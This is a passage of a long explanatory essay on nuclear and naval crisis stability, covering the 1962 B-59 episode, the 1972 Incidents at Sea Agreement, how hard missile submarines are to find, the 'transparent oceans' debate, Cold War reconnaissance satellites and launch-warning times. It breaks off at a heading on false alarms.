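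Arkhipov's only known public account is a 1997 talk, which appears in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. He said that the searchlights blinded the captain, Savitsky, who at first could not understand what was happening and might instinctively have dived and concluded that he was at war. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered the nuclear torpedo. A captain's orders allowed him to use conventional weapons without permission if his submarine came under attack. Arkhipov said that whether cannon fire from an aircraft counted as an attack depended on how one read the situation.

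If Savitsky had fired, the escalation would have been inadvertent, because the Americans would have provoked an attack with an act meant to avoid one. He could have learned what the explosions meant from a message from Moscow, but not from better sonar. American detection also helped create the danger. The Americans closely tracked three of the four submarines heading for Cuba, and according to Burr and Blanton, the two on which officers talked of firing nuclear torpedoes, the B-59 and the B-130, were among those three.

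### What the 1972 agreement requires

Soviet and American crews spent much of the 1960s harassing each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes over the American carrier Essex, killing everyone aboard. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, and in May 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from watching each other. A ship may shadow the other side's ships if it stays far enough away to avoid a collision and does not embarrass or endanger them. The agreement specifies only that ships must stay "well clear". According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, the negotiators left out fixed distances but agreed that they could return to the question.

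Ships must use agreed signals to announce their maneuvers, and must not get in the way of a carrier launching or landing aircraft. Crews may not stage mock attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships and aircraft, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots must take great care when approaching, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

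Banning mock attacks matters because the targeted ship's crew may not be able to tell a mock attack from a real one until it is too late. If neither navy practices attacks on the other, an officer will less often have to guess whether an attack is real, and he has better reason to take it seriously when he sees a gun being aimed at his ship.

The navies also give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. They pass complaints through naval attachés and meet every year to review what went wrong, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This gives an angry captain a way to complain without confronting the other ship. The meetings continued long after the Soviet Union collapsed. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented the previous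 year's.

The original agreement covered the high seas, so it probably did not apply to the 1988 bumping. The Americans claimed innocent passage, which meant accepting that they were in Soviet territorial waters. The Caron's crew still reported a violation of the agreement.

### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo, citing the retired American admiral Eric McVadon, reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement. He adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973 without a serious incident. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

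A fall from 100 to 40 is too large to be explained by chance if both years counted the same things, but they may not have. Each navy decides what to report as an incident, and the agreement changed the procedure for complaining. Some captains may have begun to report minor encounters because they now had somewhere to send complaints, while others may have settled matters by signal and reported nothing.

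Relations were also improving. The navies signed the agreement at a Moscow summit during the relaxation of tensions known as détente. The same political decisions could have produced both the agreement and better behavior at sea. Meanwhile, the Soviet navy was becoming a global force, so it came to share the American navy's interest in sailing freely.

Détente does not seem to be the whole explanation. When Lehman made his remark in 1985, relations had been poor for years, but he still thought incidents were well below their old level. Incidents did continue after détente ended. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States alleged six violations in eight days around the Harlan County, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, according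 to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022).

The Soviets did not always comply during détente either. Aceves reports that Soviet aircraft staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea in August 1979, before the invasion. The agreement probably did reduce incidents, mostly because both navies usually wanted to avoid them, but it helped much less when Moscow had decided to use a confrontation as a political signal.

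### Why the agreements with China are weaker

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1972 agreement. A March 2022 handbook on naval law, which the U.S. Marine Corps shares with the Navy and Coast Guard, sets out what they have instead:

| | Parties | Legal force | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States and Soviet Union, later Russia and Ukraine | Binding | Rules of conduct, signals and an annual review |
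| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | United States and China | Sets no binding procedures | Talks on safety, communications and avoiding accidents |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | 21 countries, including the United States, China and Russia | Not binding | Common safety rules, messages and signals |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014 | United States and China | Not binding | Rules of behavior for surface ships and, from 2015, aircraft |

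The 1998 agreement gave the two militaries a place to discuss the EP-3 collision, which they did at a special meeting in Guam that September, but it had not given the pilots any new rules to follow. The 2014 code is more useful to a crew during an encounter because it gives navies that don't normally work together a shared vocabulary. Its main purpose is to prevent misunderstanding, so it would have been valuable aboard the B-59. But a captain with orders to drive another ship away can still do so while using all the correct signals.

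Pedrozo opposes a US–China version of the 1972 agreement. He notes that it would bind only the two navies, whereas Chinese maritime agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships and aircraft between 2005 and 2009, sometimes using fishing boats and cargo ships. He also thinks that the two countries' views of the law of the sea are irreconcilable and that the existing international collision rules are sufficient. Some of his other objections are now out of date. In 2012 he argued that the Chinese navy was plainly not the American navy's equal and that such an agreement would flatter it. He counted it as having no aircraft carriers.

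His point about civilian vessels is stronger, though it could also support a broader agreement that includes coast guards and government-directed fishing fleets. The legal disagreement is harder to resolve. American and Soviet officers could agree on how to follow each other because both navies wanted the right to do it. China objects to American surveillance in its economic zone at any distance, so a rule about safe distances would not address its objection.

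### Submerged submarines, and the silence after an accident

These rules barely help submarines underwater, where collisions are hardest to avoid. The 1972 agreement requires surface ships to show a warning signal when they exercise with submerged submarines. It has no rules for how submarines should behave toward each other because the United States insisted on leaving them out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The US–China memorandum covers only surface ships and aircraft. The 2014 code is meant for submarines as well as ships, but a captain who is trying to stay hidden has little reason to use its signals, because they would reveal the submarine.

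When something goes wrong underwater, a rival may have to rely on what the submarine's owner chooses to say. On October 2, 2021, the American attack submarine Connecticut ran into an underwater mountain in the South China Sea. Five days later, the US Navy announced that the submarine had struck an object in international waters in the Indo-Pacific and that its reactor was unaffected. The Navy did not publicly identify the object as an uncharted underwater mountain until about a month after the collision.

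China's foreign ministry accused Washington of a cover-up and asked where the accident had happened, what the submarine had been doing there and whether any radiation had leaked. The Navy had a reason to delay its announcement, since a damaged submarine returning to port on the surface is unusually easy to find. But the delay was equally consistent with a leak, a spying mission or a collision with another vessel, and the word "object" was too vague to rule any of them out.

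We can't tell how much of China's suspicion came from the delay. Beijing resented American submarines in the South China Sea anyway, and its spokesmen could use the accident to say so. Still, the Navy's explanation would have been easier to believe if it had come before the accusations. None of the agreements between the two countries obliged the Navy to explain sooner.

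## Does being able to find missile submarines make war more likely?

If two rivals became equally good at finding each other's missile submarines, both might be in more danger than before.

If two rival governments could find each other's missile submarines, each would feel pressure in a crisis to use its second-strike force before losing it. Firing first could also destroy the weapons that threatened it. Each would know that the other had the same reasons to hurry, a kind of mutual fear that Schelling described. When one side can detect more than the other, it has an opportunity to strike first, and its rival has reason to fear that it will. CSIS warns that winning the undersea arms race could undermine US security if rivals who feel exposed move toward using nuclear weapons first.

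At the end of 1992, submarines carried about 42% of American warheads and about 26% of those in the former Soviet Union, according to figures Miasnikov compiled. An attacker trying to disarm a country would also have to destroy its land-based missiles and bombers. But missile silos don't move, and Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, assumes that satellites can now detect submarines in port or on the surface. Submerged submarines are therefore the hardest targets in a disarming attack.

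### Six submarines

Suppose a country has six missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of destroying each. If the six outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is *p*⁶.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all six | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 3 |
| 70% | 12% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 53% | 0.6 |
| 98% | 89% | 0.12 |

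If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each of six submarines, there is still a 47% chance that at least one survives. In the early 1990s a single Delta IV, the class of submarine that the Grayling hit, carried 16 missiles with four warheads each, enough to destroy dozens of cities. No sane government would start a war at those odds if it could stay at peace.

The risk of losing every submarine is much higher if one cause can expose them all. For example, an attacker might have a secret detection method with an even chance of working in war. If it works, the attacker destroys each submarine with 99% probability, and if it fails, with 1%. Each submarine's overall chance of being destroyed is still 50%, but the chance of losing all six rises from 1.6%, if their fates were independent, to about 47%. A stolen patrol schedule or an unnoticed flaw in a whole class of submarines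 could have this effect.

A government that thinks war is certain may also settle for less than complete success. With a 50% chance of success against each submarine, it would on average halve the number that could retaliate. The country that owns the submarines doesn't know *p*. If it fears that *p* is 90%, it may act on that fear even when its rival could manage only 50%.

### Where a hunt can fail

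To attack a submarine, a navy has to search the right water, detect the submarine, identify and locate it, and track it until the weapon arrives. If any of these steps fails, the submarine survives.

Searching for submarines takes a long time when detection ranges are short. A hunter that moves at 10 kilometers an hour and can hear a submarine 2 kilometers away on either side covers 40 square kilometers an hour. According to Stefanick, American missile submarines have access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. One hunter would need 57 years to sweep 20 million square kilometers.

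Even a complete sweep would not guarantee success, because the submarine may move into water that the hunter has already searched. If *T* is the time for one full sweep, the chance of having come within range of a randomly moving submarine after time *t* is

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

To have a 95% chance of meeting a particular submarine, hunters must search for three times as long as a full sweep takes. A 99% chance takes more than four times as long as a sweep. Fifty hunters would need well over three years to reach 95%. With that chance against each of six submarines, they would have only a 74% chance of meeting all six. In a small protected sea of 200,000 square kilometers, ten hunters would reach 95% against one submarine in about two months if nobody interfered.

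Even within detection range of a submarine, searchers face the problem of false alarms. A large search involves thousands or millions of statistical decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target or noise. At Miasnikov's assumed false-alarm rate of one in ten thousand, a million decisions an hour would produce a hundred false alarms every hour. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more submarines.

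Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. To estimate distance, the hunter has to maneuver and compare bearings, which is difficult if it can't move faster than its target without being heard. The hunter must also identify the sound correctly, and a defender can mislead it by playing a recording of one of its own submarines from a decoy. Shallow water makes the decoy more convincing because it removes some of the high frequencies that would expose the fake. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an uncrewed vehicle, the Surrogat, that can lay a false trail and travel about 1,400 kilometers, but outsiders can't confirm how well it works.

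Tracking fails when contacts are too infrequent. Six hours after the last contact, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometers. Software can join separate contacts into a path, but it can also join false alarms into one that looks just as convincing. Stefanick points out that when false alarms become dense enough, tracking algorithms can fail even with unlimited computing power.

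A hunter can skip much of this by waiting outside the submarine's port and following it out, as American submarines did in the Cold War. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Attaching a beacon to the hull would be simpler still, but Stefanick thinks it very unlikely to work. The owner can guard and inspect its submarines in port, and could also detect any signal strong enough for the hunter to receive.

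Experts disagree about how hard it would be to destroy a submarine once it has been found. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at MIT, considers it fairly easy, using another submarine, an uncrewed vehicle or a missile that carries a torpedo. Miasnikov thinks it can be hard in a surprise attack in Russia's home waters, where American ships and aircraft could not approach secretly and a submarine could move away during a missile's flight. At 5 knots the submarine would travel less than 5 kilometers in half an hour, so a torpedo that searched for its target might still find it. But six such attacks would have to succeed almost simultaneously, before any surviving crew received an order to fire.

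### Could American submarines find Russian ones?

Miasnikov tried to answer this question in 1994 with the sonar equation. He estimated how far away an American attack submarine might hear three kinds of Russian submarine. These are his more realistic figures for the ocean and shallow seas, and mostly favorable ones for the Arctic:

| | Noisy | Quiet | Very quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ocean | Several hundred km | 10–20 km near the surface, 1–3 km deeper down | Several hundred meters |
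| Shallow seas, with a towed array | Tens of km | Less than 5–10 km | Less than 1 km |
| Central Arctic | Up to about 100 km | Up to 40 km | Usually less than 1 km |
| Edge of the Arctic ice | About 2 km | About 1 km | Undetectable |

Weather affects detection almost as much as quieting the submarine does. In a wind of 10 meters per second, the detection range for a quiet submarine in shallow water falls to about 300 meters. At the edge of the Arctic ice, grinding floes make so much noise that even a noisy submarine may escape detection.

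Miasnikov concluded from these figures that American submarines could not plausibly trail Russian missile submarines day after day in the Barents Sea, the Sea of Okhotsk or near the ice edge. Russia had stopped sending its missile submarines across the open ocean because their newer missiles could reach most of the United States from home waters. The older submarines were noisy, and their shorter-range missiles meant they had to cross waters that the United States and its allies watched closely.

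His conclusion depends on Russia building quiet submarines, maintaining them and operating them carefully. He did not know the submarines' real noise levels, and he considered only the sonar of attack submarines, not seabed networks or detection from space. But he mostly assumed conditions that favored the hunter, so detection ranges in ordinary conditions should be shorter.

Later evidence mostly supports his view of the direction of change. Stefanick finds that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar. Shipping has recently been raising background noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, which would cut detection ranges by two-thirds under spherical spreading. China's submarines are harder to judge. A Chinese source from the early 2000s put the noise of the country's newer missile submarines at 120 decibels, which would match Miasnikov's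 "quiet" model if both figures were measured the same way. The US Office of Naval Intelligence published a less favorable comparison in 2009.

### Two ways to protect a missile submarine

The United States hides its missile submarines in the open Atlantic and Pacific, mostly without escorts. Their defense depends on making the search for them impractical. Stefanick believes an adversary would have to spend enormous sums on searching and still could not count on finding them.

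Russia and China rely more on guarding their submarines, because their boats are easier to hear and their bases lie close to American allies, who can watch the boats leave. Both countries keep their submarines in bastions, areas near home that they can defend with ships, aircraft, attack submarines, mines and seabed sensors. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and analysts believe China uses the South China and Yellow seas.

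An American submarine that enters a bastion is both hunting and at risk of being hunted. Suppose that the defenders' sensors would take 10 days on average to find it, and that it would take 30 days on average to find a missile submarine. If both searches are random, the chance that the defenders succeed first is

(1/10) / (1/10 + 1/30) = 75%.

Doubling the number of sensors halves the defenders' average time to 5 days and raises this to about 86%. Even if the American crew finds the missile submarine first, it can pass over its own side's sensors and expose the American submarine following it. The defenders can also use active sonar freely, since they don't need to hide. In a multistatic system, one device sends a pulse and several silent receivers listen for the echo, so an intruder can hear the transmitter but cannot locate the receivers.

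Stefanick argues that new technology will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. A country can install, power and repair sensors in its own waters more easily than in a rival's, and can connect them by cable. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

Two rivals could improve their sensors at the same pace without becoming equally able to destroy each other's submarines, because each would gain most near its own coast. Stefanick assumes that all three countries can get their submarines safely from port to deep water, but acknowledges that little is publicly known about how they do it.

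Leaving a bastion would be dangerous too. A 2021 Chinese naval study estimated how well American and Japanese sensors could hear submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer-wide passage from the East China Sea to the Pacific. Against a slow submarine, an array towed by a ship had a range of only 1 to 6 kilometers, but a long seabed array had a range of 5 to 63 kilometers. Watching the strait might take two seabed arrays in the best conditions and 25 in the worst.

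Bastions are also expensive. Ships and submarines that guard missile boats cannot fight elsewhere, and the guards themselves are targets in a conventional war.

### When conventional war threatens nuclear forces

Barry Posen, an American political scientist, argued in the 1980s that a navy could threaten a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. He developed the argument in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*. In a war in Europe, NATO would have needed to protect its shipping from Soviet attack submarines, and the US Navy preferred to fight them in the north, near Soviet bases. Soviet missile submarines were in the same waters. American crews hunting attack submarines might have sunk some missile submarines by mistake, and attacks on nearby airfields and radars would have weakened the forces protecting the rest.

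Soviet leaders would have seen their second-strike force shrinking, without knowing whether the Americans intended this. In Posen's account, such a misunderstanding was more likely because military organizations tend to prefer offensive plans, political leaders may not know the details of those plans, and neither side can be sure what is happening in wartime.

Suppose that a bastion holds 6 missile submarines and 18 attack submarines, and that intruders sink whichever they meet. On average, one in four of the submarines they sink will be a missile submarine, so after eight sinkings the defender will probably have lost about two of its six, a third of its missile submarines at sea. The defender may see this as the beginning of a disarming attack, even though its enemy may regard it as a successful conventional campaign.

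A disarming strike needs near-perfect detection, but the danger Posen describes can arise with less. Detection good enough to sink a few submarines may frighten the defender, even if the attacker has almost no chance of destroying them all. American missile submarines largely avoid this problem by hiding alone in the open ocean, whereas a bastion puts missile submarines in the middle of the conventional battle.

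Better classification could make war less likely, because a crew that can tell a missile submarine from an attack submarine can choose to spare the missile submarine. But a crew ordered to destroy missile submarines needs the same ability, so it gives the defender little reassurance.

Under the Maritime Strategy of 1986, the US Navy openly planned to attack Soviet missile submarines from the start of a conventional war, so Moscow would have been right to think such attacks were deliberate. According to Stefanick, current American strategy documents don't call for such attacks, but in 2018 the US commander in the Pacific said that China's missile submarines "must be countered", and a former naval officer wrote in 2020 that the Navy was contemplating attacks in Russia's bastions.

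A recent analysis of China's fleet, quoted by Stefanick, suggests limiting anti-submarine operations near missile submarines to reduce this risk. But this would also give Chinese attack submarines a refuge from which to sink American ships. A president losing a conventional war might find the limits hard to keep.

It isn't clear how far a frightened defender would go. Launching all its nuclear weapons would invite retaliation from American submarines it could not find, so a rational government would probably take a smaller step, such as putting its other forces on alert or threatening limited nuclear use. Posen's argument is plausible, but nobody has observed the danger it describes because no two nuclear powers have fought a war of this kind.

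### Will the oceans become transparent?

The second-strike argument would become much stronger if new technology let countries find submarines anywhere. Some analysts expect such technology. *Transparent Oceans*, a 2020 report from the Australian National University, suggests that hiding missile submarines may become impossible by the 2050s. According to an article from City St George's, University of London, the sea may be as transparent to sensors by the 2030s as the sky became to radar in the twentieth century.

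Their technical case rests partly on the limits of quieting. Active sonar can find a silent submarine, and a missile submarine is a steel object around 170 meters long that inevitably disturbs the water and the Earth's magnetic field. Several traces too weak to reveal it individually might do so together. In principle, a network that combines raw data from its sensors before checking for a target can detect fainter targets than the sensors can separately. AI could combine the data, and uncrewed vehicles could carry sensors where crewed ships would be too expensive or too vulnerable.

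China is trying to build such a network. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software that combines their data. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok. It describes this as an early demonstration of what China plans to do across several seas.

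Horowitz takes the effort seriously, particularly in waters near China, but reports that the system is still in research and prototyping. He thinks AI is unlikely to make the whole ocean transparent because communicating under water is so difficult. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data and can reveal the sender. This makes it hard for a network of many mobile sensors to share raw data where cables don't reach.

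Quantum magnetometers use the behavior of atoms to measure magnetic fields very precisely, but a submarine's magnetic disturbance falls with the cube of distance. Coy calculates that a tenfold improvement in sensitivity would therefore only slightly more than double the detection range. The maker of a sensor for American helicopters claims a range of 1,200 meters. Stefanick mentions claims of 6 kilometers for newer quantum devices, a range that would require a sensor about 125 times as sensitive. Such a sensor would also pick up more natural disturbances and could be easier to fool with decoys. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum sensor mounted on a drone, but Horowitz notes that using it to track submarines would take a huge network even in a limited area such as the Taiwan Strait.

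Uncrewed vehicles are a harder problem for the skeptics. Stefanick doubts that they can trail missile submarines reliably in the next decade or two, partly because they lack endurance. But Horowitz lists two Chinese designs, both about 40 meters long and under test in 2025, with a claimed range of 18,500 kilometers. Travelling that far at 5 knots would take about 83 days, as long as many submarine patrols. If the claim is accurate, the vehicles' limited endurance may not protect missile submarines for long. Such a vehicle would still have to be quiet enough to avoid notice, keep up with the submarine, and follow it without human help.

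In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar would improve detection, and would do so gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely.

Some early advocates of the transparency argument have qualified it. Bryan Clark, a former American submariner, argued in a study that new sensors and computing were making submarines much easier to detect, as Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* reported in 2015. But he has also written that new sonar alone won't make the oceans transparent, and that American submarines remain the world's quietest.

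The skeptics have the stronger argument about the open ocean over the next decade or two. Claims about the 2050s are much harder to refute because they don't depend on any existing sensor. Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans* that how transparent the ocean is depends on whose submarines are hiding, who is looking for them and where. China might make the South China Sea dangerous for American attack submarines but still be unable to find an American missile submarine in the Pacific.

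### What if the other side doesn't know?

Public research may not reveal whether a navy can find its rival's missile submarines, because a navy that learned how would try to keep it secret. Some would find this secrecy reassuring, since a government cannot panic about a threat it hasn't noticed. On this view, a new ability to find submarines is destabilizing only when the other side learns of it.

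The Cold War offers some support. From the early 1960s to the late 1970s, American forces trailed Soviet nuclear submarines throughout their deployments and were prepared to attack them, according to *Is America's Dominance Below the Seas Coming to an End*, from the Washington defense think tank CSBA. Cote notes that American missile submarines could hide in the oceans but Soviet ones could not, and that this was kept highly secret. Moscow must have known about some of the trailing, especially after the 1970 collision with the American submarine Tautog. But it apparently did not understand how vulnerable its submarines were until John Walker, an American spying for the Soviets, and his accomplices revealed it.

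The discovery did not cause a nuclear crisis. The Soviet Union obtained better quieting technology, and its newer missiles allowed it to keep its submarines closer to home. The United States responded in the 1980s with a more aggressive strategy, which raised the risks if a war began. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* (2023) argues that easy detection of missile submarines has caused destabilizing behavior in the past. In this case, however, the Soviet Union mainly reacted by making its submarines harder to find, which eventually made its second-strike force more secure.

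One case can't establish a rule, particularly as the Soviet Union also had a large force of land-based missiles and so could respond slowly. A country with most of its survivable weapons on a few submarines might react differently. The Soviet Union also had years to build quieter submarines, whereas a government that learned of its vulnerability during a crisis would have no time to fix it and might consider using its weapons before it lost them.

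The word "only" in the claim is also wrong. Secrecy spares the vulnerable side from fear, but it doesn't reduce the other side's temptation to attack. It may even increase that temptation, because a rival that doesn't know its submarines can be found won't take precautions. Secretly trailing submarines also causes collisions, which can turn into political confrontations even if no one intends to attack.

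If China or the United States comes to believe that its missile submarines are exposed, it may put more weapons on alert, even if the rival's sensors do not work. China's plans for a transparent ocean are public, and American officials are already hearing testimony about the threat.

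## Did satellites and early-warning systems on both sides reduce the danger?

During the Cold War, American and Soviet reconnaissance satellites photographed the other side's missile sites, airfields and shipyards, and analysts could spend weeks studying the pictures. Early-warning satellites and radars were built to detect missiles already in flight, which left leaders only minutes to act. The photographs probably made war between the two countries less likely. Early warning has a more mixed record, because the systems that could show there was no attack also produced false alarms.

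### What the first photographs showed

In *The Long Peace* (1987), the historian John Lewis Gaddis partly credited satellites with keeping the superpowers from fighting each other. Each side tolerated the other's satellites overhead, so both had less reason to fear a surprise. Gaddis called this arrangement the "reconnaissance satellite regime". By peace he meant only that the rivalry stayed stable. As an essay on E-International Relations points out, he knew that the period was full of limited wars, revolutions and civil wars.

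*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) recounts that Washington knew very little about Soviet forces before it had satellites. Some American maps of Soviet regions dated from tsarist times, and the KGB caught most of the agents the United States sent in. President Truman's journals suggest he seriously considered a first strike, and General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bombers, urged the government to consider one.

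In February 1960 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles able to reach the United States by 1961. That August, a satellite from the secret Corona program sent back film of Soviet territory. A month later the CIA lowered its estimate for 1961 to between 10 and 25. By 1962 American analysts had found six such missiles in the entire country. During the Cuban missile crisis, clouds hid Cuba from Corona's cameras, but its pictures of Eastern Europe showed no significant preparations for war, which helped Kennedy judge that Moscow was not planning a major attack.

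These pictures calmed Washington partly because they happened to show that the Soviet Union was behind. In 1964 the CIA credited it with at most 197 long-range missiles and 220 heavy bombers, when the United States had more than 800 missiles and 1,100 bombers. If Corona had found 200 missiles in 1960, the discovery might have strengthened the case for striking first. We know much less about how Moscow reacted, since most of the Russian archives remain closed. Khrushchev had encouraged others to overestimate his missile force, and in October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians count this among Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the next year.

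Muszyński-Sulima probably gives the Corona satellites too much credit for ending serious talk of preventive war. Truman had considered the idea most seriously around the Korean War, a decade before the satellites, and U-2 spy planes had already shown in the 1950s that the feared Soviet lead in bombers did not exist. But the United States stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union after one was shot down in May 1960, while the satellites could keep photographing the country.

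Satellites, like sonar, could also help an attacker, because a photograph of a missile silo reveals its location. Aaron Bateman used declassified documents to trace how reconnaissance contributed to more flexible American targeting, both conventional and nuclear, late in the Cold War, according to the Space Policy Institute's *SPI Professor Aaron Bateman Published in The International History Review* (2024). Because a silo can't move, both governments had a reason to prepare to fire their silo missiles before incoming warheads could reach them.

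### Why each side let the other's satellites pass

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev refused. He had less to gain, because Soviet spies had little trouble getting information inside the United States. Two years later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which crossed American territory without permission. This made it awkward for Moscow to object when American satellites crossed Soviet territory.

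The two governments wrote this tolerance into law in 1972, when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and an Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required each country to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase for its own satellites and other sensors. Neither country could interfere with the other's sensors if they operated within international law, or deliberately hide things in ways that impeded verification.

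The Interim Agreement, as reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same promises. Under both agreements, the ban on concealment did not require either country to change how it already built, assembled, converted or overhauled weapons, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could presumably keep it. The ban also covered only what the agreements regulated, so a government could still hide other weapons.

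Within those limits, Washington and Moscow had agreed that observing each other from orbit was not a hostile act. The United States and China have never reached a similar agreement about surveillance ships, and their crews have clashed over it.

### Are countries with spy satellites attacked less often?

In "Spying from Space" (2021), the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke tested whether reconnaissance satellites discourage attacks in general, using data on militarized disputes between countries from 1950 to 2010. They found that countries with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

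Early and Gartzke argue that a large attack depends heavily on surprise, and a government that knows a satellite is overhead can't count on it. A government that sees no attack coming also has less reason to strike first. Satellites help attackers too, but they argue that this advantage mostly affects bargaining, because everyone knows about it. But when a human spy discovers a weakness, his government is tempted to keep quiet and attack, because the enemy would repair the weakness if the government revealed that it knew.

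The finding concerns whether the threatened country has satellites, and its rival may have none. To isolate the effect of both rivals having satellites, a study would need to compare pairs in which both have them with pairs in which only one does.

It is also hard to know whether the satellites prevented the attacks, because most of the early owners had nuclear weapons, which also discourage invasion. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have no effect, that nuclear-armed countries suffer one major attack a century, and that other countries suffer four. If 80% of satellite owners have nuclear weapons, they will average 1.6 attacks a century. If only 5% of countries without satellites have them, those countries will average about 3.9. Satellite owners would then be attacked less than half as often, even though the satellites had no effect. Controlling statistically for nuclear weapons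 can correct for this, but it relies on countries that had only one of the two, and there were few of them in this period.

Early and Gartzke also studied attacks, and governments presumably intended most of them. A satellite that deters a planned invasion may do nothing to prevent a collision or a misreading.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that a government may attack even when its preparations are visible. Shortly before the invasion, Early and Gartzke wrote for Good Authority, a political science website, that satellites had made it impossible for Russia to hide its buildup and might make President Putin reconsider. They acknowledged that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. After the invasion, they wrote in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. Many observers had suspected Putin of bluffing, partly because he made demands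 of the West instead of hiding the threat. Ukraine had only just acquired its first reconnaissance satellite, so the case doesn't refute a finding about countries that own them. Still, Ukraine and its supporters had excellent pictures from American and commercial satellites, and these did not prevent the war.

### How sensors detect a missile launch

A missile's exhaust is largely hot water vapor and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 and 4.3 micrometers. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight at these wavelengths, so the Earth looks fairly dark and a missile stands out (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The lower atmosphere also hides the missile, so a satellite using the shorter wavelength can't see it until it is 10 to 15 kilometers up, typically about a minute after launch.

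The American satellites of that time swept a line of roughly 6,000 detectors across the visible face of the Earth every ten seconds. The system discarded signals below a set threshold and compared each remaining bright spot with the sweeps before and after it. Between sweeps, a missile would usually move into another of the kilometer-wide squares the detectors covered, while reflected sunlight would hardly move. Soviet satellites instead viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle along the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile would appear against the black of space.

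Ground radars send out radio pulses and wait for echoes, so sunlight that fools a satellite will not fool them. But they can't see over the horizon. If a missile is at distance *d* and the Earth's radius is *R*, the missile becomes visible at a height of roughly

*d*² / 2*R*.

A missile 2,000 kilometers from a radar must climb to about 310 kilometers before the radar can detect it, far higher than it must climb for a satellite to detect it. Radar therefore detects the launch later than a satellite does, and the delay depends on the radar's location.

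### How many minutes remain

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, explains that it appeals to governments because they can still retaliate with missiles that would be easy to destroy in their silos, which eases the pressure to use them or lose them. But it also risks retaliation against an attack that never happened.

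Podvig compared the time each country would have:

| | Attack on the United States | Attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of a submarine's missile | About 25 minutes | About 15 minutes or less |
| Time left when satellites and radar have both confirmed an attack | About 20–25 minutes in most cases | About 15–17 minutes, or as little as 10 |

The United States has more warning time than Russia because its radars are farther from the missiles' likely targets and because Russia did not keep submarines close to the American coast. American submarines could fire from much closer to Russia, and in 2006 Russian satellites could not detect launches from the Pacific. Forden and colleagues calculated in 2000 that missiles from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after radar first detected them, while missiles from the Pacific could do so with no warning.

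In that time, officers have to evaluate the warning, leaders have to decide, and crews have to receive the order. Podvig believes the Soviet Union recognized this was impractical in ordinary times. It assumed in its planning that a crisis would come first, during which it could raise its forces' readiness and move its leaders to protected command posts.

### What happened in four false alarms

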